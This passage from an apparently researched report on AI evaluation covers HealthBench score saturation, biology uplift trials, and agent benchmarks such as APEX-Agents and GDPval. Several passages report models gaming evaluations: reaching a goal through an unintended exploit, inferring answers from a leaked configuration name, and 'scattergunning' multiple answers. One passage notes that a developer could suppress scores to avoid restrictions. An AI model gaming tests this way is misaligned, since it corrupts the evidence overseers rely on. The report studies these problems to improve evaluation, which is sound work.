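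Many developers don't report even a simple margin of error. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 articles about benchmarks, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The GPT-6 Astra system card includes confidence intervals for its tests of fixed jailbreak prompts but not for HealthBench.

### HealthBench from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra

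OpenAI now reports four versions of HealthBench. Besides the original there is Hard, with more challenging conversations, and Consensus, which relies on criteria that at least two physicians have validated. Professional, the newest, covers clinicians' own uses of chatbots. The table gives length-adjusted scores from OpenAI's Astra card, and its last column shows the change in the raw scores:

| Test | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | Change from GPT-5.5 to Astra | Change without length adjustment |
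|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 56.5 | 57.0 | 58.3 | +1.8 | −1.5 |
| Consensus | 95.6 | 95.5 | 95.5 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Hard | 31.5 | 33.1 | 36.6 | +5.1 | +0.4 |
| Professional | 51.8 | 60.5 | 64.7 | +12.9 | +11.0 |

Consensus never separated models by much. In an earlier OpenAI chart, without length adjustment, GPT-4o scored 88.7 on Consensus and o3, a later reasoning model, scored 92.8. On the original test the gap was much wider, with scores of 32.0 and 59.8. The high Consensus scores may mean that current models have mastered these basic requirements. They also show that the grader can't be wrong 10% of the time both when a requirement is met and when it isn't, since no model could then score above 90.

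A test like this can still show that a model has gotten worse, as the physicians' criteria did for the medical model in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*.

Astra's Hard score is 5.1 points higher than GPT-5.5's, but only 0.4 points higher without the length adjustment, so nearly all of the improvement comes from shorter answers. Getting about the same unadjusted score with a quarter less text benefits users, but it is little evidence that the model knows more about medicine.

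On the original test, Astra's raw score is lower than GPT-5.5's and lower than o3's 59.8. OpenAI believes this version is approaching a noise ceiling for frontier models, the score above which differences reflect grading errors and disagreement among experts instead of quality. It recommends Professional for measuring further progress, mainly because gains on Professional have been much better predictors of gains on other tests it had held back. This is the right kind of evidence, but OpenAI doesn't publish the comparisons or say how it estimated the ceiling.

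Random grading errors alone probably can't cap scores near 58. If 10% of verdicts are wrong in each direction, an observed score of 58.3 corresponds to a true score of about 60, and a perfect answer would still get 90. The actual rubrics and length adjustment are more complicated than this formula, but they would have to change the result enormously to lower the ceiling that far. GPT-5.1 reached 64.2 before the length adjustment, so some of the missing points were attainable.

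Other causes seem more likely. Some criteria may require things that a good, concise answer doesn't need, or that other physicians would dispute. Recent models may also not have improved much at giving this kind of advice. The test would then be what Akhtar and colleagues call stagnated, and a better model could still outscore the others. The published scores are consistent with either explanation.

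### What Professional adds

Professional covers consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research, according to *OpenAI claims new ChatGPT model outperforms physicians on clinical tasks* (Becker's Physician Leadership). According to the abstract of OpenAI's paper on the test, reproduced on the benchmark site Wizwand, the developers selected examples from 15,079 candidates for quality, difficulty and how well they represented real use. Examples that were difficult for recent OpenAI models are about 3.5 times as common in the test as among the candidates. In about a third of the examples, physicians were deliberately trying to make a model fail.

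The scores at launch, in April 2026, show how easily someone could mistake stagnation for saturation. Wizwand's *Clinical Reasoning on HealthBench Professional (525 cases)* credits these figures to OpenAI's paper:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 48.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 47.0 |
| GPT-5 | 46.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 45.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 43.8 |

For these five models and 525 cases, the saturation index is 0.92, which counts as very high, so the test would have looked saturated when it was brand new. Yet ChatGPT for Clinicians, a product that uses GPT-5.4, had already scored 59, and by September Astra had reached 64.7. The five OpenAI models in the Astra card range from 51.8 to 64.7, which gives an index of 0.45. Even that overstates how saturated the test is. If scores vary by 30 points from case to case, the gap between the best and worst of these models is about seven times its standard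 error.

Part of the rise is probably a selection effect, as with PRBench's Hard subsets, because OpenAI favored cases that were difficult for its models at the time. This may have lowered the scores of GPT-5.4 and its predecessors, but it is unlikely to explain Astra's 4.2-point lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, since both came out after the test.

Physicians also answered the Professional cases, working in their own specialties with unlimited time and web access. Wizwand's *Medical Question Answering on HealthBench Professional* puts their score at 43.7, 21 points below Astra's. Akhtar and colleagues deliberately leave human performance out of their definition of saturation, because models can pass the human level and still differ from one another. But the physicians' low score makes it hard to interpret the 35 points Astra is still missing. Astra may write much better answers than specialists do,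 or the rubrics may reward thoroughness that busy specialists consider unnecessary.

The same page lists GPT-5.4 as the grader for the physicians' answers. If GPT-5.4 also graded the models' answers, OpenAI's models may have had an advantage over Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which trailed GPT-5.4 by only 1.1 and 4.3 points. Self-preference matters less for the rise from GPT-5.5 to Astra, because both are in the same family as the grader.

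### What the biology tests show

The best-known evidence that knowledge tests saturate quickly comes from biology, and it concerns multiple-choice tests rather than rubric-graded answers. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (Ho and Berg, 2025), an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, reviewed how eight AI companies test whether their models could help someone develop biological weapons. Closed questions with automatic marking made up about 40% of Anthropic's tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. Most of the published multiple-choice tests saturated rapidly. Models scored below experts on most of them in early 2023 and clearly above experts by June 2025.

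Three published tests were the most common, and they differ in what they ask:

- WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge, many of which Ho and Berg compare to quiz questions.
- LAB-Bench covers general biology work. In one part, its designers inserted artificial errors into published laboratory procedures, and the model has to find them.
- The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) asks how to solve problems in difficult virology experiments, often with images. Its designers wanted practical knowledge that people can't find online, and expert virologists with internet access scored only 22.1% on questions in their own specialties.

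In June 2025, Ho and Berg considered the first two largely saturated, but not VCT. These findings are 18 months old, so they don't show that VCT still separates the best models. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found mixed changes from earlier models across its biology benchmarks and no distinct step up in ability.

None of this is direct evidence about rubrics. A multiple-choice test has an answer key, so a correct choice always earns its point and the highest possible score is close to 100, unless the key is wrong. When models cluster near the top, they have either mastered the questions or learned to exploit the options. Scores that cluster at 58 on a rubric test are much harder to interpret.

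VCT also used closed questions, but it kept telling models apart for longer than the other two tests, probably because specialists filled it with problems they had met in practice. This agrees with the finding that expert-curated tests stay useful longer and that the answer format makes little difference. Rewriting an easy quiz as essay questions is therefore unlikely to keep it useful for much longer.

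### Is the method exhausted, or only some of the tests?

One could conclude that we can learn little more about the best models from rubric-graded chat answers. Scores on HealthBench Consensus haven't changed, scores on the original HealthBench have hardly changed, and much of the apparent progress on HealthBench Hard comes from shorter answers. On PRBench, GPT-6.2 Astra scores lower than GPT-5, a much weaker model from 2025. If newer models are better and rubric scores don't show it, the scores may mostly measure how closely a model's style suits the rubrics.

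New tests can also saturate quickly. EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Leads MedChemBench With 84.5% Score* (2026) reports on a test of 99 cases from early drug discovery. GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 58%, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 82.0%, GPT-6 Astra 83.3% and GPT-6.2 Astra 84.5%. With 99 cases and the same 30-point spread, the margin for two independent runs is 8.4 points, so the test separates GPT-5.6 Sol from the three later models but can't reliably rank those three.

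The alternative view is that only particular tests have stopped telling models apart, and that harder ones still can. HealthBench Professional is strong evidence for this. OpenAI tested the same models on it and on the original HealthBench, with the same kind of length adjustment, and found gains several times as large on Professional. If the method itself were exhausted, changing the questions and criteria shouldn't have helped this much. LifeSciBench also left plenty of room for higher scores, even on its text-only tasks.

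Other kinds of tests are saturating too. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzle games, and 100% on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. When the testing firm Artificial Analysis replaced three largely mastered tests in its index of model intelligence, it continued to test knowledge. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* explains that the new tests measure economically useful work, reasoning and the ability to recall facts without guessing. Factual recall became worth measuring again because models now also have to recognize what they don't know.

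How designers score the answers can matter as much as what they ask. Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives separate results for accuracy and completeness on MLCR-AA, a test that checks answers against a record:

| Place | Accuracy | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | GPT-6.2 Sol, 98.9% | Claude Sonnet 5.5, 64.8% |
| 2 | GPT-6.1 Terra, 98.3% | Claude Opus 5.5, 63.3% |
| 3 | GPT-6.2 Astra, 96.7% | Claude Fable 5.1, 61.1% |

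The top models' accuracy scores on the test are almost as high as they can go. On completeness, the best model still falls more than a third short of a full score, and it comes from a different company than the most accurate model. The top three are close together on completeness too, but a better model could still move ahead of them. Rubrics are well suited to measuring completeness.

The evidence therefore favors the view that individual tests saturate, but a harder rubric may delay this by only months. Professional's top score among OpenAI's main models rose by almost 13 points in about five months. If that pace continued, the score would reach 90 in less than a year, and the test could stop distinguishing the leading models well before then. Bad criteria may also account for some of the points that models still miss.

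Before publishing a test, designers could estimate how much room it leaves for models' scores to rise. They could give experts the rubric, ask them to write the best answers they can within a sensible length, and score those answers with the same automatic grader used for the models. A model scoring 58 would have plenty of room to improve if the experts averaged 90, but little if they averaged 65. In the second case, the designers would know to fix the criteria or the grader before looking for harder questions.

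## Do good written answers help people do hands-on work?

A test that separates models well may still be a poor guide to whether their answers help people do physical work. A grader can use a rubric to establish that instructions are correct and complete, but this doesn't show whether someone can carry them out.

Suppose the father who takes warfarin buys a finger-prick device to check at home how quickly his blood clots. He asks a chatbot how to use it, and every sentence of the reply is correct. The test can still fail. Getting a large enough drop of blood onto the strip in time takes practice. He may not notice that a reading is implausible. If the device shows an error, he may ask why it isn't working without mentioning that the strips spent a day in a hot car, because he doesn't know that this matters. He may also run out of strips or give up.

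OpenAI describes failed experiments, ambiguous images and conflicting observations as a normal part of laboratory work, so a beginner often can't tell whether anything has gone wrong. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes tacit knowledge (the part of a skill that is hard to put into words) and experimental skill as significant barriers for non-experts, even when AI gives them the information. It describes the evidence that AI helps in the laboratory as mixed.

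Most of this evidence comes from biology because governments and AI companies want to know whether chatbots could help untrained people make biological weapons. The laboratory trials use harmless materials as stand-ins.

### How an uplift study works

An uplift study measures how much AI adds to what people can already do. Researchers randomly assign participants to two groups, so that the groups differ only by chance in ability and motivation. One group gets AI, while the control group usually keeps ordinary internet access, because the aim is to measure what a chatbot adds to search engines and videos.

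Both groups get the same task, materials and time. Assessors who don't know which group a sample came from then measure the result of the work, such as whether the cells are alive. The researchers choose the main outcome in advance so they can't pick the most favorable one later.

If 30% of the AI group and 20% of the control group succeed, the ratio of their success rates is 1.5. The 95% interval around that ratio is a range of ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If the range includes 1, the AI may have made no difference.

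The task also has to be the right difficulty. If almost everyone in the control group succeeds, AI can't raise the success rate much, and if almost everyone in both groups fails, there are too few successes to compare.

### Eight weeks in the laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest trial of this kind, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the summer of 2025. The researchers assigned 77 people to an AI group and 76 to an internet group. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

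The five tasks were pipetting (measuring out very small volumes), growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus, and measuring RNA. Growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus formed the core sequence, which modeled how a laboratory makes a virus from its genetic code. Participants received goals but no instructions and had to pick their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

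The AI group could use the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the software that normally blocks dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in using AI before random assignment.

| Task | AI group | Internet group | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pipetting | 81.8% | 77.6% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells | 68.8% | 55.3% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
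| Assembling DNA | 15.6% | 18.4% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus | 18.2% | 11.8% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 10.4% | 6.6% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| Whole core sequence | 5.2% | 6.6% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

The main outcome was completing the core sequence, which four people in the AI group and five in the internet group did. The comparison therefore depends on nine successes, and its interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6.

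Hong and colleagues planned the trial assuming success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without. There were so few successes that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. It therefore gives no good reason to think AI was useless, though it makes a very large benefit unlikely.

After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results of all five tasks in one statistical model. They estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (interval 0.74 to 2.62), and that the probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

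The clearest benefit was in growing cells. The AI group succeeded about six days sooner on average, and among participants who attended nearly every session, 79.7% succeeded with AI and 62.5% without. But the researchers didn't correct for testing several tasks, so a favorable result on one of them is weaker evidence than if it had been the only task tested.

The trial also recorded partial progress, much as a normalized score gives credit for an answer that doesn't pass. The AI group was ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps. This is weaker evidence than 21 independent leads would be, because anyone who reaches a late step has already passed the earlier ones, so a single early lead can be counted at several steps.

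Participants' own opinions were less favorable to AI. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Those who used AI more weren't significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells, although people who were struggling may have used it more.

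### Wrong advice or clumsy hands?

The beginners' lack of manual skill probably doesn't fully explain these results, because the models also gave some bad advice. In the chat records, Hong and colleagues found that participants got usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but that models often gave wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but requested the right ones at about the same rate.

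In November 2026, the biosecurity organization SecureBio and RAND published a closer look at the DNA task. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, explain that the original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right pieces of DNA. Since only 12 completed the task, the hands-on work seemed to be the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had asked for several pieces, with the right ones among them, and the laboratory notebooks showed what they did next:

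| Stage | People in the AI group |
|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Completed the task | 12 |

So 31 of the 60 could not have succeeded on their last attempt, however well they worked. Of the 29 who could have, 41% did, compared with 21% of all 56. The 41% figure may overstate the beginners' manual skill, because people who chose correctly may also have been more careful workers. Even with the right pieces and a suitable method, 17 people failed, so practical difficulties were still common.

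Choosing the pieces requires no manual work, only reading and comparing sequences, so a written test can include it. Rodriguez and colleagues found that the 2025 models did much worse when prompts were poor, and that 2026 models no longer make several of the same mistakes. An expert who writes a test question includes the relevant details and uses the right terms, while a beginner may do neither and may not recognize a wrong answer. The difference between experts' and beginners' questions therefore probably explains some of the gap between test scores and laboratory results.

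The cell-growing results also cast doubt on the idea that manual skill explains everything. Hong and colleagues had expected this task to be hard because people usually learn it from a mentor, but 55.3% of the internet group managed it without a mentor or a chatbot. In *When AI outgrows our best scientists*, Donoughe argues that scientists overestimate how hard it is to put their knowledge into a form others can use. The result fits this view, though Donoughe is not a neutral source, having led SecureBio's AI group, which builds written tests.

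### Ten beginners at Los Alamos

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a smaller trial at Los Alamos National Laboratory that looks more encouraging at first. The participants were ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and the other five had only the internet. They had to make bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin. The task took three days, and anyone who failed could try again.

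On the first attempt, three of the five people in the ChatGPT group completed all three days, compared with one of the five in the internet group. After two attempts, four people in the ChatGPT group and three in the internet group had done so. The most important outcome was whether the finished samples contained proinsulin. Laboratory analysis found it in samples from three people in the ChatGPT group and two in the internet group.

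Romero-Severson and colleagues give no intervals and say the study was too small for statistical significance. The ratio of 3 to 2 is 1.5, with a rough 95% interval from 0.4 to more than 5. Even the larger gap on the first attempt could easily be luck. If AI made no difference and four of ten people succeeded, three or more of the four would be in the AI group about 26% of the time.

The two trials disagree less than their headlines suggest, since 1.5 is close to the 1.42 that Hong and colleagues estimated for a typical task. What differs is how many people finished. Half of the Los Alamos participants produced proinsulin, while 6% of those in Massachusetts completed the core sequence. Several features of the Los Alamos trial made success more likely:

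- The task took three days, and a technician had confirmed beforehand that it worked with the supplied materials.
- Participants received what they needed and did not have to find it in a list with irrelevant items.
- When people got stuck, an expert helped them, for example with writing another prompt.

Help from experts let the researchers observe more of the procedure, but it also made the groups more alike, because experts solved problems for the internet group that ChatGPT might have solved for the other group.

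The researchers' observations are more useful than the success rates. In preparatory sessions, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that worked with video and speech. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on equipment that didn't have one. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, but participants then complained that the answers were too detailed and slowed them down. Rubrics with only positive criteria tend to give such detailed answers high scores.

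### Trials that score written work

Most other uplift studies score something the participants write. In a 2024 RAND study, Mouton, Lucas and Guest had people plan a hypothetical biological attack and found no significant difference between plans written with and without a chatbot. The chatbots often refused to help, which may have hidden some of what they could do. Also that year, OpenAI tested 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students on written tasks. Access to GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points out of 10 for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

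Anthropic reported larger effects in 2025. Beginners with Claude wrote clearly better plans for acquiring a biological weapon than those without it, which contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. But Anthropic also reported that even the best plan contained mistakes that would have made it fail. A plan can earn many points and still fail because of one error, like the LifeSciBench answer with a single wrong primer.

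*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough of the text-based trials, and it used test answers instead of plans. In it, 57 beginners worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest set. Ten people without a science background alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47 had technical backgrounds and usually did one coding or long-form task, either with or without AI.

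AI raised the beginners' accuracy from about 5% to 17%. The abstract describes those with AI as 4.16 times as accurate, but 4.16 (interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, the odds of a right answer with AI divided by the odds without it. Their accuracy was about 3.4 times as high. On the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), AI raised their score from 5.1% to 27.7%, above the expert virologists' 22.2%. But the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the beginners.

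Participants in a written test can also submit the model's work as their own. Zhang and colleagues found that answers in the AI group were longer, had more step-by-step lists and often seemed to contain text from a model. If someone copies a correct answer from a chatbot, the trial measures the chatbot again. In a laboratory test, participants can't complete the task by copying text, because they have to carry out the steps themselves.

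Even so, beginners using AI did not always match the models working alone. On LAB-Bench, beginners with AI scored 42.2%, while a model alone scored 60.5%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions, beginners with AI scored 27.8% and the best model alone scored 21.1%. Some participants had found questions from both tests online, so these results call for some caution.

AI did not improve scores on the long-form virology task. The internet group scored 58.2% and the AI group 53.4%, a difference that could be due to chance. Zhang and colleagues think AI didn't help because every participant was given the key research paper and didn't have to find it. The researchers also left out part of the instructions by mistake. If supplying the paper does explain the result, a good document can replace much of what a chatbot adds, and the uplift a trial finds depends largely on what the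 AI group is compared with.

### Did text scores predict laboratory success?

Hong and colleagues chose models that had scored highly on biology tests. One model, OpenAI's o3, had outscored 94% of expert virologists on the VCT. Specialists and experienced forecasters who knew of such results predicted that 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group would complete the core sequence. Only 5.2% of the AI group and 6.6% of the internet group did, so the predictions had overestimated the beginners as well as the AI.

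The text-based trial by Zhang and colleagues used many of the same models at about the same time, which allows a rough comparison. Odds ratios are the fairest measure, because a group that already succeeds 55% of the time can't triple its success rate. The odds ratio was 4.16 for written answers and ranged from 0.8 to 1.8 across the five laboratory tasks. The people and the problems were different, so this gap isn't due only to the difference between writing and doing. Still, anyone who estimated the practical benefit from the written result would have greatly overestimated it.

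Neither trial can show whether models with higher test scores help people more. Participants could switch freely between models, so no group used only a weak one or only a strong one. Testing this would require assigning several models with different scores to separate groups. So far, the evidence against text scores is only that a high score didn't guarantee a large benefit.

Scores for each type of task might have predicted practical help better than an overall score. In the Massachusetts trial, AI seemed to help people with growing cells, where they needed an explained procedure, but not with assembling DNA, where they needed exact sequences. GPT-Rosalind, a later model, showed the same contrast on LifeSciBench, doing far better on communication tasks than on DNA constructs. Two matching results are thin evidence, but they suggest that anyone using a rubric test to judge practical help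 should first look at the type of output.

The laboratory trials also don't measure how much AI helps trained scientists, who can spot a bad suggestion and ask a better question. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a report by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT, which found that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory. This finding is about how people use AI, so it can't replace a randomized trial. Outside biology, Hong and colleagues point to trials in education, software development and political persuasion whose results often differed from what the benchmarks would have suggested.

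### SecureBio's case for written tests

If text scores predict so poorly, one might conclude that researchers should spend their money on laboratory trials. SecureBio's *The Role of Evals in the Biorisk Evidence Hierarchy* argues against this. It ranks four kinds of evidence about whether AI makes biological attacks more likely:

| Evidence | Strength | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments from general principles | Cheap and quick | Won't convince a skeptic |
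| Tests of the model on a computer | Cheap, comparable and repeatable | Uncertain link to real work |
| Uplift studies in a laboratory | Most convincing before an attack | Slow and expensive |
| Actual attacks or near misses | Strongest | Too late, and AI's part may be hard to prove |

SecureBio compares computer-based tests to test-tube studies of a new drug, which come between theory and trials in patients. It accepts that computer-based tests have serious faults. Questions can leak into training data, a standard test may not reveal everything a model can do, and a company could deliberately suppress a score that would trigger restrictions.

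The most persuasive reason to rely on written tests is that a low score can rule out a danger. If a model does badly even though testers tried hard to get good answers out of it, it probably lacks the knowledge to guide anyone through the work. A high score can't confirm the danger in the same way. Since 2025, models have outscored experts on most of the older biology tests, so this reason no longer applies to those tests.

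The cost advantage of written tests over uplift studies is smaller than it seems. SecureBio estimates that a new test costs tens to hundreds of thousands of dollars and a large uplift study costs millions. One of the leaders of the Massachusetts trial, writing for METR (2026), an organization that evaluates AI models, reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and estimates that the VCT cost $0.4 million and LAB-Bench $2.9 million. By these figures, LAB-Bench, a widely used test, cost more than the trial. Tests are much cheaper to rerun on a new model, but if models surpass the experts within months, designers soon have to pay for a harder test.

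### What laboratory trials can't do

The time a trial takes is a bigger problem than the money. According to METR, the Massachusetts trial needed four people's full attention for more than a year, and companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Hong and colleagues published the results six months after the last session. As of December 2026, the models they tested are several generations old, and the reanalysis by Rodriguez and colleagues gives a specific reason to expect better advice from newer ones. The trial is still good evidence about mid-2025 models and a useful baseline for what beginners can do with the internet alone, but it is poor evidence about the help a beginner would get today.

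Larger trials would give clearer results but take even longer. If 6.6% of people succeed without AI, a trial using the same kind of one-sided test needs about 250 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling of that rate. That is more than three times as many as Hong and colleagues had. An easier task would require fewer people, but it might no longer resemble the work that matters.

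Romero-Severson and colleagues go further, arguing that people and situations vary too much for uplift studies to rely on statistical tests, and that researchers should concentrate on describing how people use AI and where they go wrong. The reanalysis of the DNA task supports the call for description, because a problem that wasn't visible in the success rates showed up in notebooks and chat records. But description can't replace the comparison between groups. With five people in each group, nobody can tell whether the AI helped or the more capable people happened to get it.

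Uplift studies can also miss a real effect. In Massachusetts, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph of the cells might have helped a model spot a problem. Users with more practice might have benefited more. Donoughe expects controlled studies to overestimate performance in some ways and badly underestimate it in others. SecureBio warns that readers may take a negative result to mean there is no risk, even when the study's design could not have detected one.

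Even so, the Massachusetts results seem to have influenced people who assess the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk spanned a notably narrower range after they saw the results and one another's forecasts. Because they saw both at once, the trial may explain only part of the narrowing.

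### Using each to check the other

The METR post proposes large trials about twice a year, with written tests for every model released in between. SecureBio wants to go further and find "correlates of uplift", test results that reliably rise and fall with success in the laboratory. The idea comes from vaccine research, where a blood test for antibodies can sometimes replace a long trial. Researchers would note where AI advice failed people in a trial, write test questions about those failures, and check whether models that score higher also help people more.

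Researchers could start with the DNA task by giving newer models the beginners' original questions, poor wording included, and using a rubric to check whether the advice would have led to the right choice. This test would be cheap and more realistic than one with questions written by experts. Like any test that uses a fixed conversation history, it couldn't show how a better first answer would have changed the beginner's next question. Researchers would still need a new trial to confirm that better answers to these questions lead to more successful experiments.

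## Does grading chat answers tell us less as AI agents do the work?

When an AI agent does the work itself, graders can check what it produced or changed, so a convincing plan alone no longer earns points. But someone still has to define what counts as finished work, often with a rubric.

### Four ways to grade an agent

Suppose the father's pharmacy gives an agent three jobs. It has to add a warning to the ordering software for customers who take warfarin, mark ibuprofen as unsafe in the father's file, and write to his doctor about the headache. Graders can check the work in these ways:

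| Method | Check in this example | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Run tests on the result | Place a trial order for ibuprofen and see whether the warning appears | Faults that no test looks for |
| Inspect the final state | Compare the father's file with a correct copy | Damage done elsewhere along the way |
| Apply a rubric to the finished document | Check that the letter mentions the warfarin and the headache | Anything the rubric leaves out |
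| Check the steps | Search the log for other customers' files that the agent opened | Whether the result is any good |

Software can run the tests and compare the records, which avoids the errors of a model grader. *AutoSwarm* (2026), a study of agents that work in teams, uses one such programming benchmark, LongCLI-Bench. Agents build, extend or repair software in 20 tasks, and automatic tests check the code and the state of the computer.

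Exact checks can be too strict. ThinkingBox-Bench, one of the tests in *Mining Agent Skills from Production Traces* (2026), has 516 support tasks in areas such as car insurance and hotel bookings. A run passes only if the company's records end up matching a reference copy, so an agent that makes the right decision but enters it in a nonstandard form fails.

A correct result also may not show how the agent got it. In one task from the cybersecurity test ExploitBench, GPT-6 Astra couldn't exploit the software flaw it was supposed to use. According to OpenAI, it recalled a different published flaw and used that to reach the goal. In another test, models had to pick which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. Some interim versions of Astra inferred the number from a software setting whose name contained the words "single true". OpenAI discovered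 this by reading the transcripts and retired the test partly because of it.

### APEX-Agents

Rubrics remain common in agentic tests because much professional work ends in a document or a message. For the test in *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026), teams of bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on each of 33 project scenarios. They produced the emails, spreadsheets and other files that a real project would, with an average of 166 files per project.

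An agent receives one of 480 tasks and must complete it using these files and applications such as mail and spreadsheets, without web search. One task asks for a company's price-earnings ratio, using the share price in a valuation model and the earnings in the annual accounts. Experts who had not seen the tasks before attempted 96 of them and took an average of 1.37 hours per task. They also found minor faults in 10% of the tasks.

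Only 58 of the 480 tasks require a file. The other 422 end in a written message, which a model grader checks much as it would check a chat answer. Each task has about four yes-or-no criteria, and the agent passes only if it meets all of them. The grader receives the result and a list of changed files, but not the agent's steps.

The grader agreed with experts on 736 of 747 sampled verdicts, a kappa of 0.96. It wrongly passed 1.3% of unmet criteria and wrongly failed 1.9% of met ones. These error rates are far lower than those of most graders discussed earlier, probably because many criteria concern a single figure or fact.

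The best agent in January 2026, Gemini 3 Flash, passed 24.0% of the tasks, and GPT-5.2 passed 23.0%. Results varied a lot between attempts. In eight attempts at each task, GPT-5.2 passed 40.0% of the tasks at least once but only 11.0% every time. The 11.0% figure matters more to someone who relies on the agent without checking its work.

In July 2026, the test's publisher Mercor, a company that recruits experts and licenses training data, found that agents were gaining points by giving several answers to questions with one right answer. *Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) calls this "scattergunning". It worked because the criteria checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere in the response. Chat rubrics have a similar problem, since extra facts raise a model's score when no criterion penalizes them.

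Bennett and colleagues reduced the test to 240 tasks, made sure each had one findable answer, and told the agents not to hedge. They also used a new grader that gives no credit for hedged answers. It catches far more hedging but wrongly fails 8.0% of met criteria, compared with 5.3% for a version without the special instructions.

Scores have risen quickly. An agent using Gemini 3.5 Flash reached 49.6% on the old version by mid-2026, according to Mercor, and Claude Fable 5.1 led the new version in September with 68.6%. By November, Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* ranked Gemini 4 Carbon first with 84.2%.

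This series exaggerates the progress somewhat. Bennett and colleagues say that clearer tasks raised scores overall. Vidgen and colleagues had also published all the original tasks, rubrics and model answers, so later models may have trained on them. It is unclear whether 84.2% is a pass rate, because Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents* ranks agents mainly by the average share of criteria met, while the September announcement ranks them by tasks passed.

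### GDPval

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) does not use a fixed rubric score for its main results. It contains 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, including nursing, accounting and film editing. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based the tasks on their own work and estimated that a task takes seven hours on average. The model receives the request and any reference files and must produce a finished product, such as a spreadsheet, slide deck or video.

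Experts in the same occupation then compare the model's product with a colleague's, without being told which is which. In 2025, they rated 47.6% of Claude Opus 4.1's products as good as or better than the human version. This single percentage combines appearance, where Claude did particularly well, with accuracy, where GPT-5 did.

This method is slow. For the published results, Patwardhan and colleagues had experts make nine comparisons for each of 220 tasks, and each comparison took over an hour on average, for a total of roughly 2,000 hours of expert work per model. Graders also still disagree about quality when they judge finished work instead of chat answers. The experts agreed with one another 71% of the time, and an experimental automatic grader agreed with them 66% of the time. In *Joules-to-GDP* (2026), three low-cost models that compared products from GDPval agreed with each other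 on 72.3% to 77.2% of verdicts.

Patwardhan and colleagues argue that grading by comparison has no upper limit, because a stronger model's work can replace the human product as the standard. Even so, top models can become hard to tell apart. Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* compares models directly and rates them on the Elo scale used in chess. The top five models, from three companies, score between 1830 and 1866. The first would be expected to beat the fifth in about 55% of comparisons, and each model's rating has a margin of error of about 26 points.

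New tasks spread the scores out again. Mercor wrote 132 tasks in the style of GDPval and tested models on both sets:

| Model | GDPval | GDPval Extended |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 85.9% | 76.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 88.3% | 75.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 86.5% | 70.9% |
| Muse Wonder | 87.0% | 70.0% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 86.6% | 68.7% |

The range among these models grows from 2.4 points to 7.7, and Gemini moves from last place to first. Mercor may grade differently from Patwardhan and colleagues, so its percentages may not be comparable to the 47.6% from 2025.

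### ABC-Bench and a laboratory robot

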